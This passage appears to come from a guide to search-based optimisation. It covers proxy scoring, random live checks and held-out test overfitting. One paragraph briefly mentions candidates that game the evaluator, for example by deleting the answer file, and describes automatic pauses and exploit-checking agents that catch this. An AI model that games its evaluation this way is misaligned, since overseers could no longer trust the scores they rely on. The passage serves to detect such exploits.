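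Jin and Rasheed describe a measure that scores a proxy on which candidates it selects. If the search keeps three of 12 candidates, the proxy scores 11 points for selecting the truly best one, 10 for the second best, 9 for the third and nothing for any other. A perfect proxy scores 30, and random selection averages 7.5. A proxy that picks the best and third best but misses the second scores 20. As the total falls towards 7.5, the program should use more real evaluations. The measure requires the true fitness of all 12, so it best suits generations in which every candidate gets a real evaluation.

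Live tests of a few randomly chosen candidates are also worthwhile, because they can reveal good candidates that the proxy has wrongly rejected. Tests of the leaders can reveal only overrated candidates.

A sudden jump in the score is a reason to inspect the candidate that caused it immediately. The candidate may be a real breakthrough, but it may also have deleted the answer file or produced a force too large for the computer to store. The search can pause automatically when a score exceeds a known physical or mathematical limit, or when it rises much faster than usual. Agents that check for exploits can inspect the other candidates.

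### When a held-out test becomes another proxy

A held-out test is trustworthy only while it isn't used to choose which candidates survive. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a coding agent, each of which would solve 50% of all problems of a certain kind. It tries them on 100 held-out problems and keeps the highest scorer. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the winner will score about 59% on average. The extra 9 points come from luck on those 100 problems, and the winner will still solve only 50% of new ones.

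The same thing can happen even if no one formally chooses a winner. If the team changes the mutation rate whenever the held-out score is disappointing, and keeps the changes that raise it, information from the test gradually enters the search. Something similar happened with Allen and Karjalainen's trading rules. Their program saved rules that did well on two further years of prices, but most of those rules failed the final test.

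The remedy is to keep a third set of tests and use it once, after the team has made every choice. If the result is disappointing and the team revises the search, it needs a new set for the next final check. Live evaluation has an advantage here because new visitors or building sites provide fresh cases each time.
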